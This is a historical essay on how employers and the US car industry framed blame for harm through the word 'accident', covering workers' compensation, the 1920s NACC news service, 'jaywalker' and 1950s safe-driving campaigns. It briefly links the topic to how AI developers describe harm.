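# The word "accident" in the US car industry and the language AI companies use for harm

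## What the word "accident" says, and how employers used it before 1920

Americans have called collisions between cars "accidents" for about a century. According to a popular story, car makers promoted the word in the 1950s to make road deaths look like fate, and the federal government later had to ask the public to drop it. The story's dates are wrong, and its account of how the industry influenced the word's use also needs checking. The industry's best-documented press campaign dates from 1924, when the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC, the trade body of the main US car makers except Ford) ran a news service for newspapers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made the federal request in 1997.

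The story about the word "accident" assumes that people who hear it conclude that nobody is to blame, and that companies benefit when they do. Employers and injured workers were arguing over the word before car makers had much reason to care about it, because a worker's compensation could depend on it. AI developers (companies that train AI models or release them to others) now face the same issue, because they have to choose words for the harm their products do.

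### Four meanings

Someone who calls an event an accident may mean that nobody intended it, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody could have prevented it, or that nobody was at fault. People don't separate these meanings in conversation, but three ordinary cases show how they differ.

| Case | Not intended | Not foreseen | Not preventable | Nobody's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drunk driver hits another car | True | False: the danger is well known | False | False |
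| A tree falls on a car in a storm | True | Depends on whether the tree was visibly rotten | Depends on the same thing | Depends on whether an owner ignored the rot |
| Brakes fail because of a defect the maker knew about | True | False for the maker, true for the driver | False | False |

Only the first meaning applies in all three cases. Neither the drunk driver nor the brake maker wanted a crash, but both had reason to expect one, and both are at fault. The brake case also shows that anyone who calls a crash "unforeseen" needs to say who did not foresee it.

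Dictionaries do not settle which meaning is right. Richtel (2016), in *It's No Accident*, reported that Jeff Larason, the director of highway safety for Massachusetts, had posted a Merriam-Webster definition to show that people misuse the word. The definition describes an unexpected happening "not due to any fault or misconduct on the part of the person injured", which clears only the injured person. A pedestrian run over by a drunk driver has had an accident in this sense, even if the driver belongs in prison. One of Larason's critics asked why human error can't be an accident "even if the error is preventable". On the first meaning, it can be. *Stephen's Commentaries*, an English legal text, went further and counted a mishap as an accident whether or not another person's negligence had caused it. Safety researchers still use the word this way. *Analysis of the Characteristics of Fatal Accidents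 in the Construction Industry*, a paper on China, defines accidents as always unintentional and allows either error or chance as the cause.

Doubts about the word "accident" are much older than the car. Loimer and Guarnieri (1996), in *Accidents and acts of God*, studied its history in statistics, law and religion. They found that people interested in public health had recognised in the 1600s that unintended injuries were neither random nor unexpected, and that legal scholars of the 1800s thought the word useless for technical purposes. The word did not appear in the Bible until the mid-1900s, and then only in a paraphrased edition. The related phrase "act of God" is more plainly religious, and Misra (2026), in *Tort, theology, and the colonial mind*, traces the ideas behind that legal phrase to Christian theology. Loimer and Guarnieri worry that people who lack a clear definition substitute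 an image, which may do damage.

*Accidents*, a piece of household medical advice from 1882, already makes the modern complaint that investigation will trace such harm to somebody's ignorance, carelessness or design, whereas the ancients thought it came from heaven. In its example, a kerosene lamp bursts and sets fire to someone's clothes. It puts most of the blame on the person handling the lamp, but it also calls the man who supplied the oil "in part a criminal", because he could have tested it in five minutes at no expense.

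### Blaming chance and blaming the user

Two ways of talking about that lamp leave out the oil supplier. One is blaming chance, which means describing a harm as something nobody could have foreseen or prevented. The other is blaming the user, which means describing it as the fault of the person using or standing near the product rather than its maker. (In a factory, the worker at the machine counts as the user, and the employer who supplied the machine counts as the maker.) Most criticism of the word "accident" is about blaming chance. Jessie Singer's 2022 book *There Are No Accidents*, reviewed in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Jessie Singer and the “social autopsy”* (2022), argues that the word deflects responsibility by implying that nothing could have prevented the injury.

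The two accounts contradict each other when applied to the same event, because a worker cannot have carelessly caused something that nobody could have prevented. A company can still benefit from both, since each draws attention away from the company's equipment and decisions. Under the law that governed American workplaces until about 1911, each could also save the company money.

That law was negligence law. Fishback, an economic historian, explains that an injured worker could recover damages only by showing that the employer had failed to take due care, so the employer owed nothing for an injury caused by pure chance. A worker who proved negligence could still lose to any of three defences: that he had known of the danger and accepted it with the job, that a fellow worker had caused the injury, or that his own negligence had contributed to it. Under the last defence, a worker who was partly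 to blame could recover nothing.

Defendants outside the factory could also avoid liability for harm that happened by chance. In a nineteenth-century case before the US Supreme Court, a carrier's employee tried to open a box that turned out to hold nitroglycerine, and the explosion damaged neighbouring premises. The Court held that the carrier did not have to pay the neighbours for "the damage caused by the accident" because the carrier had no reason to suspect the contents. The Court used the word "accident" only to describe the event, and the word was not part of its reasoning.

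Few injured workers did well under these rules. About half the families of workers killed on the job received anything. Among those who did, Fishback puts the average payment at around a year's income. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, puts average compensation at about half a year's pay. Outcomes were also erratic. Holdren, in *Injury Impoverished*, compares two women who each lost a hand, or the use of one, in a laundry mangle. Nettie Blom, hurt at a Yellowstone hotel in 1900, sued and got nothing. Kathryn Carlin won her case in 1906 and got $7,500.

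Of the two accounts, employers in Pittsburgh strongly preferred the one that blamed the user. In *Work-Accidents and the Law*, the lawyer Crystal Eastman (1910) investigated the 526 deaths at work in the surrounding county between July 1906 and June 1907. When she asked managers about accidents, they almost invariably told her that 95 per cent were "due to the carelessness of the man who gets hurt". The managers used "accident" to mean an injury nobody intended, not an act of fate, since they blamed the injured man in the same sentence.

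Her own count looked nothing like theirs. She had enough evidence to judge 377 fatal accidents:

| Where the evidence pointed | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only to employers, or to those in authority under them | 113 | 30% |
| Only to the dead or their fellow workmen | 105 | 28% |
| To both sides | 60 | 16% |
| To neither | 99 | 26% |

Counting deaths instead of accidents, Eastman found the victim at least partly responsible in 132 of 410 (32 per cent), and in over half of those somebody else shared the responsibility. Setting aside men new to the job, boys, the physically unfit and the drunk, she was left with 85 deaths (21 per cent) from carelessness in the usual sense, and she put much of this down to noise, heat, long hours and the speed of the work. She offered the figures as indications, not proof, because coroners' records were sparse. Her figure for victims is if anything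 too high, because the witnesses at inquests mostly worked for the company and a foreman could clear himself most easily by blaming the dead man.

One case shows how little investigation supported the 95 per cent figure. A fourteen-year-old, whom Eastman calls Alfred Hopkins, regularly adjusted a belt on an overhead shaft with his foreman's permission. In October 1906 he was alone in the room when the belt caught him and carried him round the shaft. The company said that the shaft was more than eight feet above the floor, "so accident must have been due to carelessness".

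### Compensation without proof of fault

Workers' compensation laws changed what the word was worth. Under them an employer pays for injuries at work at a set rate, whoever was at fault. Several European countries had such laws before any American state did. The English Acts covered "injury by accident" without defining "accident". The medically trained barrister Charles Corfield (1913), in *What Is an Accident?*, reviewed what the judges had made of it:

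- A man named Fenton felt a tear inside him while working a machine and turned out to have a rupture, probably from a weakness he was born with. This became an important early step in widening the word.
- A wool sorter caught anthrax. The House of Lords called it an accident, over a judge's protest that any infection would now qualify.
- A ship's trimmer of feeble health collapsed from heat stroke in a normally ventilated stokehold and died. A majority of the Lords called it an accident. Lord Macnaghten disagreed, and put the death down to the man's physical state more than to his job.
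- A workman breathed sewer gas for six hours and fell ill. The Court of Appeal said this was no accident.
- A caretaker died of poisoning after opening up drains on several occasions. This was no accident either.

The judges looked for a definite event at a definite time. Corfield could not see why six hours in a sewer was too indefinite when a longer spell in a stokehold was definite enough. The workman needed his injury to count as an accident, because otherwise he got nothing under that heading, and the party resisting the claim had reason to call it something else. Carelessness did not defeat the claim. Corfield quotes Macnaghten's remark that a man may hurt himself by doing some stupid thing "and it is called an accident".

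American states followed, most of them between 1911 and 1920. (New York passed a compulsory law in 1910, but it was ruled unconstitutional, and the state passed another in 1913.) According to Fishback, workers under the new laws no longer had to show that the employer was at fault, and their own negligence no longer barred payment. Injured workers typically received up to two-thirds of their wages. Fishback and Kantor's *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* (1998) describes a coalition of workers, insurers and employers that supported the laws. Employers expected less uncertainty than they had with juries, and they passed some of the cost back to workers as lower wages.

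Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, gives a different account of what the word did for employers. In NPR's *When Cars Collide, Safety Advocates Say It's No 'Accident'*, he said that when workers got hurt "it was to the employer's advantage legally to call it an accident". He told Richtel that safety campaigns started using the word and that it "excused the employer of responsibility". Richtel also attributes to him the view that industry began using the word in the early 1900s.

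The last point is wrong, or at least too simple, since *Accidents* treats "railroad accident" as a stock phrase in 1882. The legal point is partly right for the years before compensation laws. An employer benefited if a court believed that nobody had been negligent, but calling the event an accident did not establish that, and injured workers who won their cases used the word too. Once a state had a compensation law, the legal advantage disappeared, because employers had to pay for accidents at work.

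A weaker version of Norton's claim holds. Under workers' compensation, an employer could pay for an accident without anyone finding that the firm had done wrong. Courts applying negligence law sometimes had to decide whether an employer should have put a guard on a machine, but compensation came from a fixed schedule and didn't require that decision. Holdren calls this "the tyranny of the table" and complains that fixed prices leave out nearly everything a person loses in an injury. They also leave out whether the employer was to blame.

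### The careless worker on the poster

Having to pay for injuries gave large firms a reason to prevent them. On the railroads, according to Aldrich, a worker's death had once cost a company perhaps $200, but cost about $2,000 after a 1908 federal law limited employers' legal defences. Companies began to guard their machines, hire safety engineers and set up safety committees. In steel, deaths per million hours worked fell from 0.40 in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, though Aldrich also credits new technology and lower staff turnover. Small firms, whose insurance premiums hardly varied with their safety record, improved less.

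Some of this work began before the compensation laws. *The job safety law of 1970* (1981), a history from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, dates US Steel's safety committee to 1908 and traces the "safety first" movement to that committee. The movement's national body came after those laws. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, company representatives agreed to form it in 1912, once industry had lost the argument over safety "in the courts, the press, and the legislatures". It became the National Safety Council, which printed posters.

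In January 1918 the National Safety Council's poster *Do This for Our Brothers in the Trenches* (1918) carried the line "To Do Your 'Bit' You Must Avoid Accidents". For Lincoln's birthday the Council issued *Abraham Lincoln Was Thinking of You When He Said* (1918), on every man's duty to protect himself from accidents. On both posters the Council claimed that 4.5 million workmen read its bulletins each week. In April its railroad section issued *The Careless Workman is Unpatriotic* (1918). These posters used "accident" to mean something a careful man avoids, almost the opposite of fate.

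Otto Nobetter, whose name is a pun on "ought to know better", is a similar example. Business interests created him to warn workers about inattention. Richtel describes him as a foolish cartoon worker whose frequent accidents left him maimed, burned, crushed and blown up. Neither Richtel nor NPR says when he was created, so the 1918 posters are better evidence of what employers were doing before 1920.

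Warnings to be careful can prevent injuries, and the firms that put up posters were often putting guards on machines as well. Still, the posters made prevention the worker's job at a time when his carelessness no longer legally excused his employer from paying for an injury. That carelessness could still affect what the public thought of the employer, and Norton sees the same method in the caricatures of careless pedestrians that car manufacturers, dealers and auto clubs later produced.

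## How car makers shaped newspaper reports of crashes in the 1920s

Unlike factory owners, who could hang posters on their own walls, car makers had to persuade whole cities, and they began from a weak position. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. Most city people still thought of the street as a public place where anyone could walk and children could play, and many saw the car as an intruder.

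### What the industry feared

Motorists could not rely on the courts to side with them. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists". In 1923 a safety expert, Charles Price, told the industry that the average juror would make a car's owner pay no matter who was at fault. Norton found that most city newspapers also routinely blamed the motorist and gave the pedestrian little or no responsibility. He described a common newspaper cartoon in which the grim reaper drives a car over children, in Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident*. Safety campaigners paraded floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children whom drivers had killed.

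In 1920 Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity over deaths could soon bring laws with "almost unbearable restrictions". Cities already had very low speed limits (the median state limit for city driving in 1906 was ten miles per hour), but the police could hardly enforce them. Some critics therefore wanted every car to have a governor, a device that stops it from going above a set speed.

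In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local ordinance requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's automotive businesses paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and in November voters rejected the ordinance by seven to one. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in 1926, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them. The chiefs wanted a higher limit, about 35 miles per hour on average.

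A governor threatened the industry in a way that a fine did not, because a governor would have taken away the speed that made a car worth buying. Norton thinks the Cincinnati petition did more than any other event to convince the industry that it had to fight for the car's place in the city. A month after the vote, Price told car makers that public understanding of the accident problem was "still in the formative stage" and needed a group such as theirs to take the lead.

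### The accident news service of 1924

George Graham took up the suggestion. He was vice president of the Chandler Motor Car Company and chaired the traffic and safety committee of the NACC, the car makers' trade body. He complained that newspapers put fatal crashes under the heading "Automobile Deaths" whether or not the driver was responsible. He doubted that drivers were responsible for more than half of these crashes, and said that in many cases the driver was "a much-to-be-pitied victim".

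Car interests in some cities already knew how to influence a newspaper:

- Roy Chapin, a founder of the Hudson Motor Company, recalled that around 1910 the *Chicago Tribune* would not name any make of car in its columns. The city's dealers all withdrew their advertising at once, and the paper soon gave way.
- The *Washington Star* often printed articles that staff at the American Automobile Association (AAA), the national motorists' organisation, had written. It ran them word for word under the names of its own reporters.
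- The Chicago Motor Club began buying space in the *Tribune* in 1923 for a series of "Traffic Talks", in which it claimed that reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people.

Buying space in hundreds of papers would have cost a great deal. Graham's plan was to have the newspapers send information to the NACC and get statistics in return. It worked in four steps:

1. The NACC supplied newspapers with blank accident forms, so that a reporter would be sure to get what Graham called "the essential facts".
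2. Reporters filled in the forms for local crashes. The NACC's request for help survives in a notice in a Utah newspaper, *Safety on Highways and in Towns Sought*. The committee wanted papers to find out the cause of each accident and send a weekly summary to its New York headquarters.
3. The NACC gathered the completed forms and drew its own conclusions about who was to blame.
4. It sent the resulting statistics back to the papers, together with its proposals for preventing accidents.

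Graham hoped newspapers would become a "clearing house" for the industry's safety suggestions and give more publicity to "the real causes of traffic accidents". In January 1924, the trade journal *Automotive Industries* said more bluntly that the real purpose was to get the press to treat automobile accidents "more fairly than in the past".

In a speech in February 1924, before the first completed forms had come back, Graham said that in most automobile accidents "the fault is with the pedestrian rather than with the automobile driver". He could have expected this result and still counted honestly, but his committee worked for companies that had just fought off a law against their product. The committee had designed the form, would judge the answers and would publish the totals, and nobody outside the industry took part in turning reporters' completed forms into published figures.

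The service reached many newspapers. According to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Statistics*, which government and industry statisticians completed in January 1926, the NACC had collected monthly figures on motor deaths since January 1924. City health departments supplied the number of deaths, and more than 300 newspapers helped with the causes. The New Republic (1926) reported that July that the NACC had examined only nearly 3,000 cases, or about ten per newspaper if they all came from those 300 papers. By comparison, cars killed more than 22,000 people in 1925 alone.

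### What the tally counted

The New Republic listed the causes in the NACC's tally in order of frequency. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Causes, most frequent first |
|---|---|
| The driver's conduct | Fast driving; breaking the rules of the road; inattention; inexperience; confusion; at the bottom, intoxication |
| Physical conditions | Fog, snow and rain; skidding; defects in the vehicle; glare from an approaching car; poor street lighting; defects in the road; confusion when drivers dim their headlights |
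| The pedestrian's conduct | Jaywalking by adults; "improper use of streets" by children; confusion; intoxication; physical disability; boys stealing rides |

The magazine did not give each group's share of the total, so its summary doesn't show whether Graham was right to predict that most accidents would turn out to be the pedestrian's fault. The NACC did report bad driving, with fast driving first among the drivers' faults and drunk driving also on the list.

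The group for pedestrians shows more clearly how the choice of categories could shift blame. It lists physical disability as a cause, but The New Republic explained that in these cases the driver had wrongly assumed that the victim could leap out of the way. The tally therefore counted a driver's mistake under the pedestrian. It also listed "improper use of streets" by children, although only a few years earlier most people in cities had thought it proper for children to play in the street. In the Utah notice, the NACC itself had listed too little playground space among the likely causes of accidents. A shortage of playgrounds is the city's fault, but the tally's wording put the blame on the child.

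The list covered car makers only under defects in the vehicle, which came between skidding and glare. A car that went far faster than any city allowed had no defect in this sense, because it worked as its maker intended. If such a car hit someone at 45 miles per hour, the tally would record fast driving. The Cincinnati petitioners would have added that somebody had built and sold a car that could do 45 in a city street, which was also true, but the tally had no place for it. A cause category, meaning one of the fixed answers on a reporting form for why a harm happened, can therefore protect a manufacturer even if every reporter fills in the form truthfully.

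### The Hoover conferences

The industry also played a large part in the government's work on road safety. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in December 1924 and a second one in March 1926. The NACC was one of eight national bodies that helped organise and pay for the first, along with railway, insurance and safety organisations. Graham chaired the committee on public relations, and Norman Damon, also of the NACC, was its secretary.

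In the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Public Relations* (1924), Graham's committee wrote that the main responsibility for safety "rests, and must continue to rest, upon the public officials". It set out duties for federal, state and city governments, the courts and the railways. It praised manufacturers for helping to draft rules on the size, weight and speed of vehicles, but gave them no duties.

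Hoover then asked the same committee to plan the second conference. In the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Public Relations* (1926), its members said they were convinced that publicity had helped to slow the rise in deaths. Automobile deaths grew by about 20 per cent in 1923 and about 7 per cent in 1924. But the first conference's publicity can explain little of the improvement in 1924, because Hoover announced the conference only that spring and it did not meet until mid-December.

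The conferences were more than a front for the industry. Hoover told the delegates in 1926 that very little was known about what caused any particular motor accident, and that the cause people reported was too often no cause at all, or only a contributing one. By then the NACC had been compiling its own figures for two years. The delegates to the second National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) wanted state and city officials to collect the statistics instead, using standard definitions and 21 headings. These included the speed and condition of each car, and separated the primary cause from contributing ones. The NACC did not obviously resist this, and one of its staff, John Long, sat on the statistics committee that had asked for standard definitions.

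The delegates spread responsibility among pedestrians, motorists and manufacturers. They wanted pedestrians to keep to crossings and pay fines if they broke the rules, and motorists to give pedestrians "safe and dignified use" of those crossings. They also urged manufacturers to make better brakes, headlights and controls, and to give drivers a better view of the road.

### "Jaywalker"

The industry did promote the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin who did not know how to behave in a city. Norton found examples of the term in print from 1909 onwards, although Scientific American credits the industry with inventing it. In a Kansas City cartoon of 1911, the jaywalkers are mostly a nuisance to other pedestrians. Motorists adopted the word. In 1909 the *Chicago Tribune* noted that chauffeurs, whom people were calling "joy riders", blamed the harm on "jay walking".

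For some years, "jaywalker" was considered a rude word. When New York's police commissioner used it in 1915 for anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name". City safety campaigns, which local car interests usually supported, made it familiar. Boy Scouts handed pedestrians cards that told them they were jaywalking, and New York alone distributed 600,000 of these cards in 1923. At a safety parade there, a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Some pedestrians resisted, including a Michigan couple who collected about fifteen warning cards by deliberately crossing everywhere except at the crosswalk. Newspaper readers and editors tried to establish "jay driver" as the opposite insult, but it never caught on. In 1924 a standard American dictionary added "jaywalker", defining it as someone who crosses a street without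 observing the traffic regulations for pedestrians.

To see whether newspaper coverage changed, Norton searched five large papers: the *Washington Post*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He found 119 articles that used some form of the word in all the years through 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. He adds that many more articles blamed pedestrians without using the word, and that their number grew at a comparable rate, but he gives no count of them.

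The timing fits the NACC's news service, but the counts don't show that the service caused the rise. Norton gives no figure for 1923, so the rise may have started before the NACC sent out its first form. He also doesn't say whether any of the five papers took part. Other events in 1924 would have put the word in the news anyway. In November the Los Angeles city council approved a traffic ordinance with fines for jaywalkers, and one of Norton's five papers was a Los Angeles paper.

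Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York City's traffic court, noticed the change as it happened. In November 1924 he complained that it was "now the fashion" to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of all accidents. He suspected a "smoke screen" to hide the industry's shortcomings and reduce pedestrians' legal rights. Cobb heard traffic cases for a living, so he is a good witness to what people were saying about them. He was less certain who was behind it, and introduced his suspicion with the words "I am not sure". It is also unclear whether his figures came from the NACC. Graham had claimed only that pedestrians caused a majority of accidents, and the claim of "almost 90%" came from the Chicago Motor Club.

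The following year, officials in Washington disagreed over the word "jaywalker". The city's new traffic director, M. O. Eldridge, came from the AAA and used it in official orders. While he was on holiday, his deputy, I. C. Moller, told the press that calling pedestrians jaywalkers was a mistake and that officials should protect people, not humiliate them. Eldridge later stopped using the word officially, but he left pedestrians worse off than before by ordering the police to arrest offenders, and they soon arrested 83 pedestrians.

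### Did the industry promote the word "accident"?

"Accident" was already the common word in the 1920s, even among people who were angry about the deaths. This is evidence against the popular story that the NACC pushed the word in place of a harsher one. Cobb used it in a sentence where he complained about blaming pedestrians. The conference's statisticians wrote "accidents" throughout their report and still called the deaths of 1924 "this unnecessary slaughter". The New Republic used both "accidents" and "automobile killings" in one article.

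The industry's own use of "accident" doesn't suggest fate either. The Chicago Motor Club headed one of its Traffic Talks "Who Is to Blame for Accidents?", which makes sense only if someone can be to blame for an accident. The NACC asked newspapers to investigate why accidents happened, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted readers to think that they just happen.

*Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) supports this reading. Its introduction lists the names that rival groups gave each other and each other's vehicles, among them "road hogs", "death cars", "the modern Moloch" and "jaywalkers". "Accident" is not on the list, and Norton himself uses it as the ordinary term. He writes that the car's image in cities recovered mainly because its defenders succeeded in "enlisting others to share the responsibility" for the deaths, and less because it killed fewer people. That describes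 blaming the user, who in this case was often a pedestrian.

The industry was also ready to blame some of its customers. Norton told NPR that it generally favoured tough penalties for reckless drivers, because they gave motoring a bad name, but did not want ordinary drivers to carry so much responsibility that driving became unattractive. In 1922 the AAA offered $25 for the best insulting name for a bad driver. The winner was "flivverboob" (a flivver was a cheap car), but the AAA did little to promote it.

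Some people in the 1920s blamed chance. After reviewing the NACC's figures, The New Republic concluded that many of the deaths were probably "inevitable" and came with a new era. The same article called for wider roads, stricter licensing and uniform traffic laws, so its writer thought something could be done. Nothing in the article suggests that its fatalism came from the industry.

The evidence so far supports the claim that car makers tried to influence which causes newspapers reported, using a form and a tally that they controlled. Norton worked through the NACC's pamphlets and the trade press of the time, but *Street Rivals* quotes no request that editors print "accident" instead of "killing". A letter from the NACC making that request would change this conclusion.

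### How the date moved to the middle of the century

Accounts that wrongly date the press campaign to the middle of the century rely on an article Joseph Stromberg wrote for Vox in July 2015. According to HuffPost's summary, that article said car lobbies had pushed newspapers to use the term "accident" in the 1920s. An earlier Vox article about jaywalking, from January 2015, also describes a campaign of the 1920s in the opening that survives in History News Network's *The forgotten history of how automakers invented the crime of "jaywalking"*.

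The story's content changed as well as its date. SkyriseCities' *The shaming of jaywalking* reproduces the January article's passage on newspapers. In that version, reporters sent the basic details of a crash to the NACC's free wire service and got back a complete article to print the next day, which shifted the blame to pedestrians. By July, in HuffPost's summary, the campaign was about the word "accident". Streetsblog's *How Journalists Help Build Car Culture* (2020) combined the two versions. It moved the service to the late 1920s and 1930s, described the NACC as a consortium of car makers, insurers and fuel companies, and said the wire service changed virtually every "crash" to an "accident".

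Several of these details are hard to reconcile with the older evidence. The NACC represented manufacturers, not insurers or fuel companies. It asked newspapers for weekly summaries, and a paper that wrote to New York once a week could not have received a finished article by the next morning. A tally of nearly 3,000 cases also falls far short of every crash in the country. Ready-made articles did exist, but the ones Norton describes came from the AAA and appeared in the *Washington Star*. Someone may have confused the two practices.

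The trade body's name is another reason to reject the 1950s date. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC) became the Automobile Manufacturers Association in the 1930s, so no organisation with the earlier name was sending accident forms to newspapers in the 1950s. The bound set of NACC pamphlets that Norton used covers 1919 to 1933. The mistake may have been easy to make because the 1950s also had well-known safety campaigns, aimed at drivers.

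## Blaming drivers in the 1950s, and the case against the car's design

In the 1950s, the car industry helped run a national campaign about road deaths, with the president of the United States as its public face. The campaign told Americans to drive more carefully, which blamed drivers for crashes rather than presenting crashes as nobody's fault. By the end of the decade, a few doctors, researchers and writers argued that the campaign ignored the car itself, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power over car design.

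### Safe Driving Day

In July 1953 Dwight Eisenhower told 28 business leaders at the White House that he wanted to save 17,000 lives a year on the roads, where about 38,000 people were dying annually. A White House conference followed in February 1954 and drew more than 3,000 delegates, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a Federal Highway Administration history. One of the ideas from the conference was Safe Driving Day, when the whole country would try to go 24 hours without a traffic accident.

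Safe Driving Day took place on 15 December 1954, after ten days of publicity. Eisenhower had asked people to obey the traffic rules, be courteous, and stay mindful of "the constant possibility of accidents caused by negligence", but he asked nothing of car makers.

The organisers compared each Safe Driving Day with a similar day a year earlier:

| | Earlier day | Safe Driving Day |
|---|---|---|
| 1954, deaths | 60 | 51 |
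| 1954, people injured | 1,807 | 966 |
| 1954, accidents | 4,907 | 3,935 |
| 1955, deaths | 81 | 89 |

Nine fewer deaths is weak evidence, because a daily toll of about 60 will often vary by eight or so by chance. The fall in injuries is much too large to be chance, but comparing one pair of days can't show whether the campaign or the weather caused it. According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time*, New York City's traffic commissioner called the day "an idea that was tried and did not work". The organisers tried again in 1955, without Eisenhower's full help because he had suffered a heart attack, and deaths went up. The *Baltimore Sun* called it a flop, and there was no third attempt.

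### Who ran the President's committee

Eisenhower set up the President's Action Committee for Traffic Safety in April 1954 to keep up the conference's enthusiasm. Its chairman was Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors (GM). The other seven members included two union officials, a farm leader, a newspaper executive and the governor of Colorado, so car makers held only one seat. But people from the car and oil industries did much of the work:

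- Curtice raised private money to pay the salary and expenses of the staff director, J. W. Bethea.
- Light Yost, GM's director of field operations, was the committee's secretary.
- Harold Miller, a retired admiral who worked for the American Petroleum Institute, was its volunteer director.

The lawyer Ralph Nader described the arrangement in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which Weingroff quotes at length. By then, an insurers' group and the Automotive Safety Foundation provided most of the pay for the committee's two senior staff, who sat in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants. Nader was an opponent of the industry, but he also had a witness from inside the committee, Bethea, who told him that the members "never want to talk about the vehicle".

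Four car executives had founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937, and the industry continued to fund it. William Ullman, a trade columnist who defended the car makers, credited the industry for this support. The foundation promoted what it called a balanced programme, which state and local officials would carry out with the support of citizens' groups. Nader traced the Action Program, a set of recommendations from a 1946 White House conference, to the foundation. Howard Pyle, the president of the National Safety Council, thought the program's origins went back further, to Hoover's 1924 conference.

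The President's committee existed largely to spread the Action Program to towns and states. The original version covered accident records, uniform traffic laws, school lessons, policing, road design, licensing and publicity. The program had no section on vehicle engineering until 1960, according to the Council. The committee's films had a similar emphasis. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024) lists eight that the committee made with the foundation and another partner, on subjects such as traffic courts and police training. The last, a six-minute film on engineering, covered vehicles along with streets and traffic operations.

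In June 1957, Curtice told the directors of the National Safety Council that the driver was the "real key to the problem". He regretted the publicity that "well-meaning but unrealistic critics" were getting for radical changes in car design, because it drew attention away from more useful work.

### "The nut behind the wheel"

People who worked in road safety had a joke for this view, that the most dangerous part of a car was the nut behind the wheel. Weingroff gives "the nut behind the wheel" as a common name for the driver in the 1950s. Nader told the Senate in 1966 that the car industry used such mottoes "to divert the public's gaze from the role of vehicle design". Neither says who coined the phrase, so we can't say the industry invented it.

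No source on these campaigns describes an attempt by car makers to promote the word "accident". Weingroff worked through the National Safety Council's magazine for the whole period and reports its slogans in detail. He uses "accidents" himself because, he explains, that was the term at the time. He mentions no campaign to promote the word, but he wasn't looking for one, so this doesn't prove that there was none. The slogans make one less likely. After Safe Driving Day failed, the Council launched "Back the Attack on Traffic Accidents!", which, like its 1918 posters, treated accidents as preventable.

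At least one critic objected to the word in the 1950s. In *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, Nader (1958) complained of the "fatalism" in calling deaths and injuries the products of "accidents". He thought it had dulled people's sense of shock and held back action. He offered no evidence for this effect, and he attributed it to common usage, not to car makers. His complaint about the industry in the same article was that its advertising had taught the public to look to stricter policing and better driving habits. The popular story about the 1950s merges these two complaints.

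### What the industry could say for itself

Drivers did cause many crashes. The National Safety Council studied 501 fatal accidents from the Christmas weekend of 1955 and found that the main factors were speed, alcohol, darkness and pedestrian mistakes. In 1959 the federal Bureau of Public Roads told Congress that drinking was a factor in up to half of fatal accidents.

Safety campaigners usually went further and said that drivers were responsible for nine accidents out of ten, and the car and the road for the tenth. This resembles the 95 per cent that Pittsburgh's managers had given Eastman fifty years before. The Bureau thought the campaigners' figure might help to make people careful but was of "doubtful validity" in any serious study, for two reasons. First, the driver, the car and the road act together, so it makes little sense to blame a crash on only one of them. Second, the crash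 often destroys the evidence about the car or leaves it where an investigator can't reach it.

John Connor, the Secretary of Commerce and a former GM director, later said that accident reports tended to be written in terms of traffic violations. An officer who has to say which rule somebody broke will usually find a driver who broke one, and has no reason to examine the door latch. The cause categories in the car makers' 1924 news service had the same weakness.

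Connor also disputed the idea that a small group of bad drivers caused most accidents. The Bureau had found that almost entirely different people had accidents each year. Taking everyone who had two or more accidents in one year off the road would have barely changed the next year's total. The Bureau also reported that studies of driver training were too poorly designed to show whether it worked, and that the standard licence tests had little relation to safety.

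The industry's other defence was that customers did not want safety. Its favourite example was the 1949 Nash, which came with seat belts. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, reports that Nash put them in 40,000 cars and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. George Romney, who headed the company that Nash became part of, said that buyers had asked dealers to take them out. According to Nader, however, the belt was meant to hold a passenger sleeping on the reclining seat. Nash did not advertise it as crash protection, left it out of the owner's manual and hid it under the seat. If Nader was right, the Nash was weak evidence of whether people would pay for safety.

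### Ford and General Motors on seat belts

Ford tried a better test in 1956, after a quarrel with GM about whether belts worked at all.

Researchers at Cornell University had begun to collect detailed reports on what happened to people inside crashed cars. They found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many motorists believed it was safer to be thrown clear. They recommended seat belts and stronger door latches. In 1954, the American Medical Association asked car makers to consider fitting belts to every car.

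Ford and Chrysler gave Cornell $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half the project's budget. GM refused to contribute. Cornell's director appealed to Curtice, who by then chaired the President's committee, but Curtice would not change the decision. Ford also compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar cars that had none, matched for type and speed of crash, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts. The sample was small, and careful drivers may be more likely to buy belts, but the result agreed with Cornell's.

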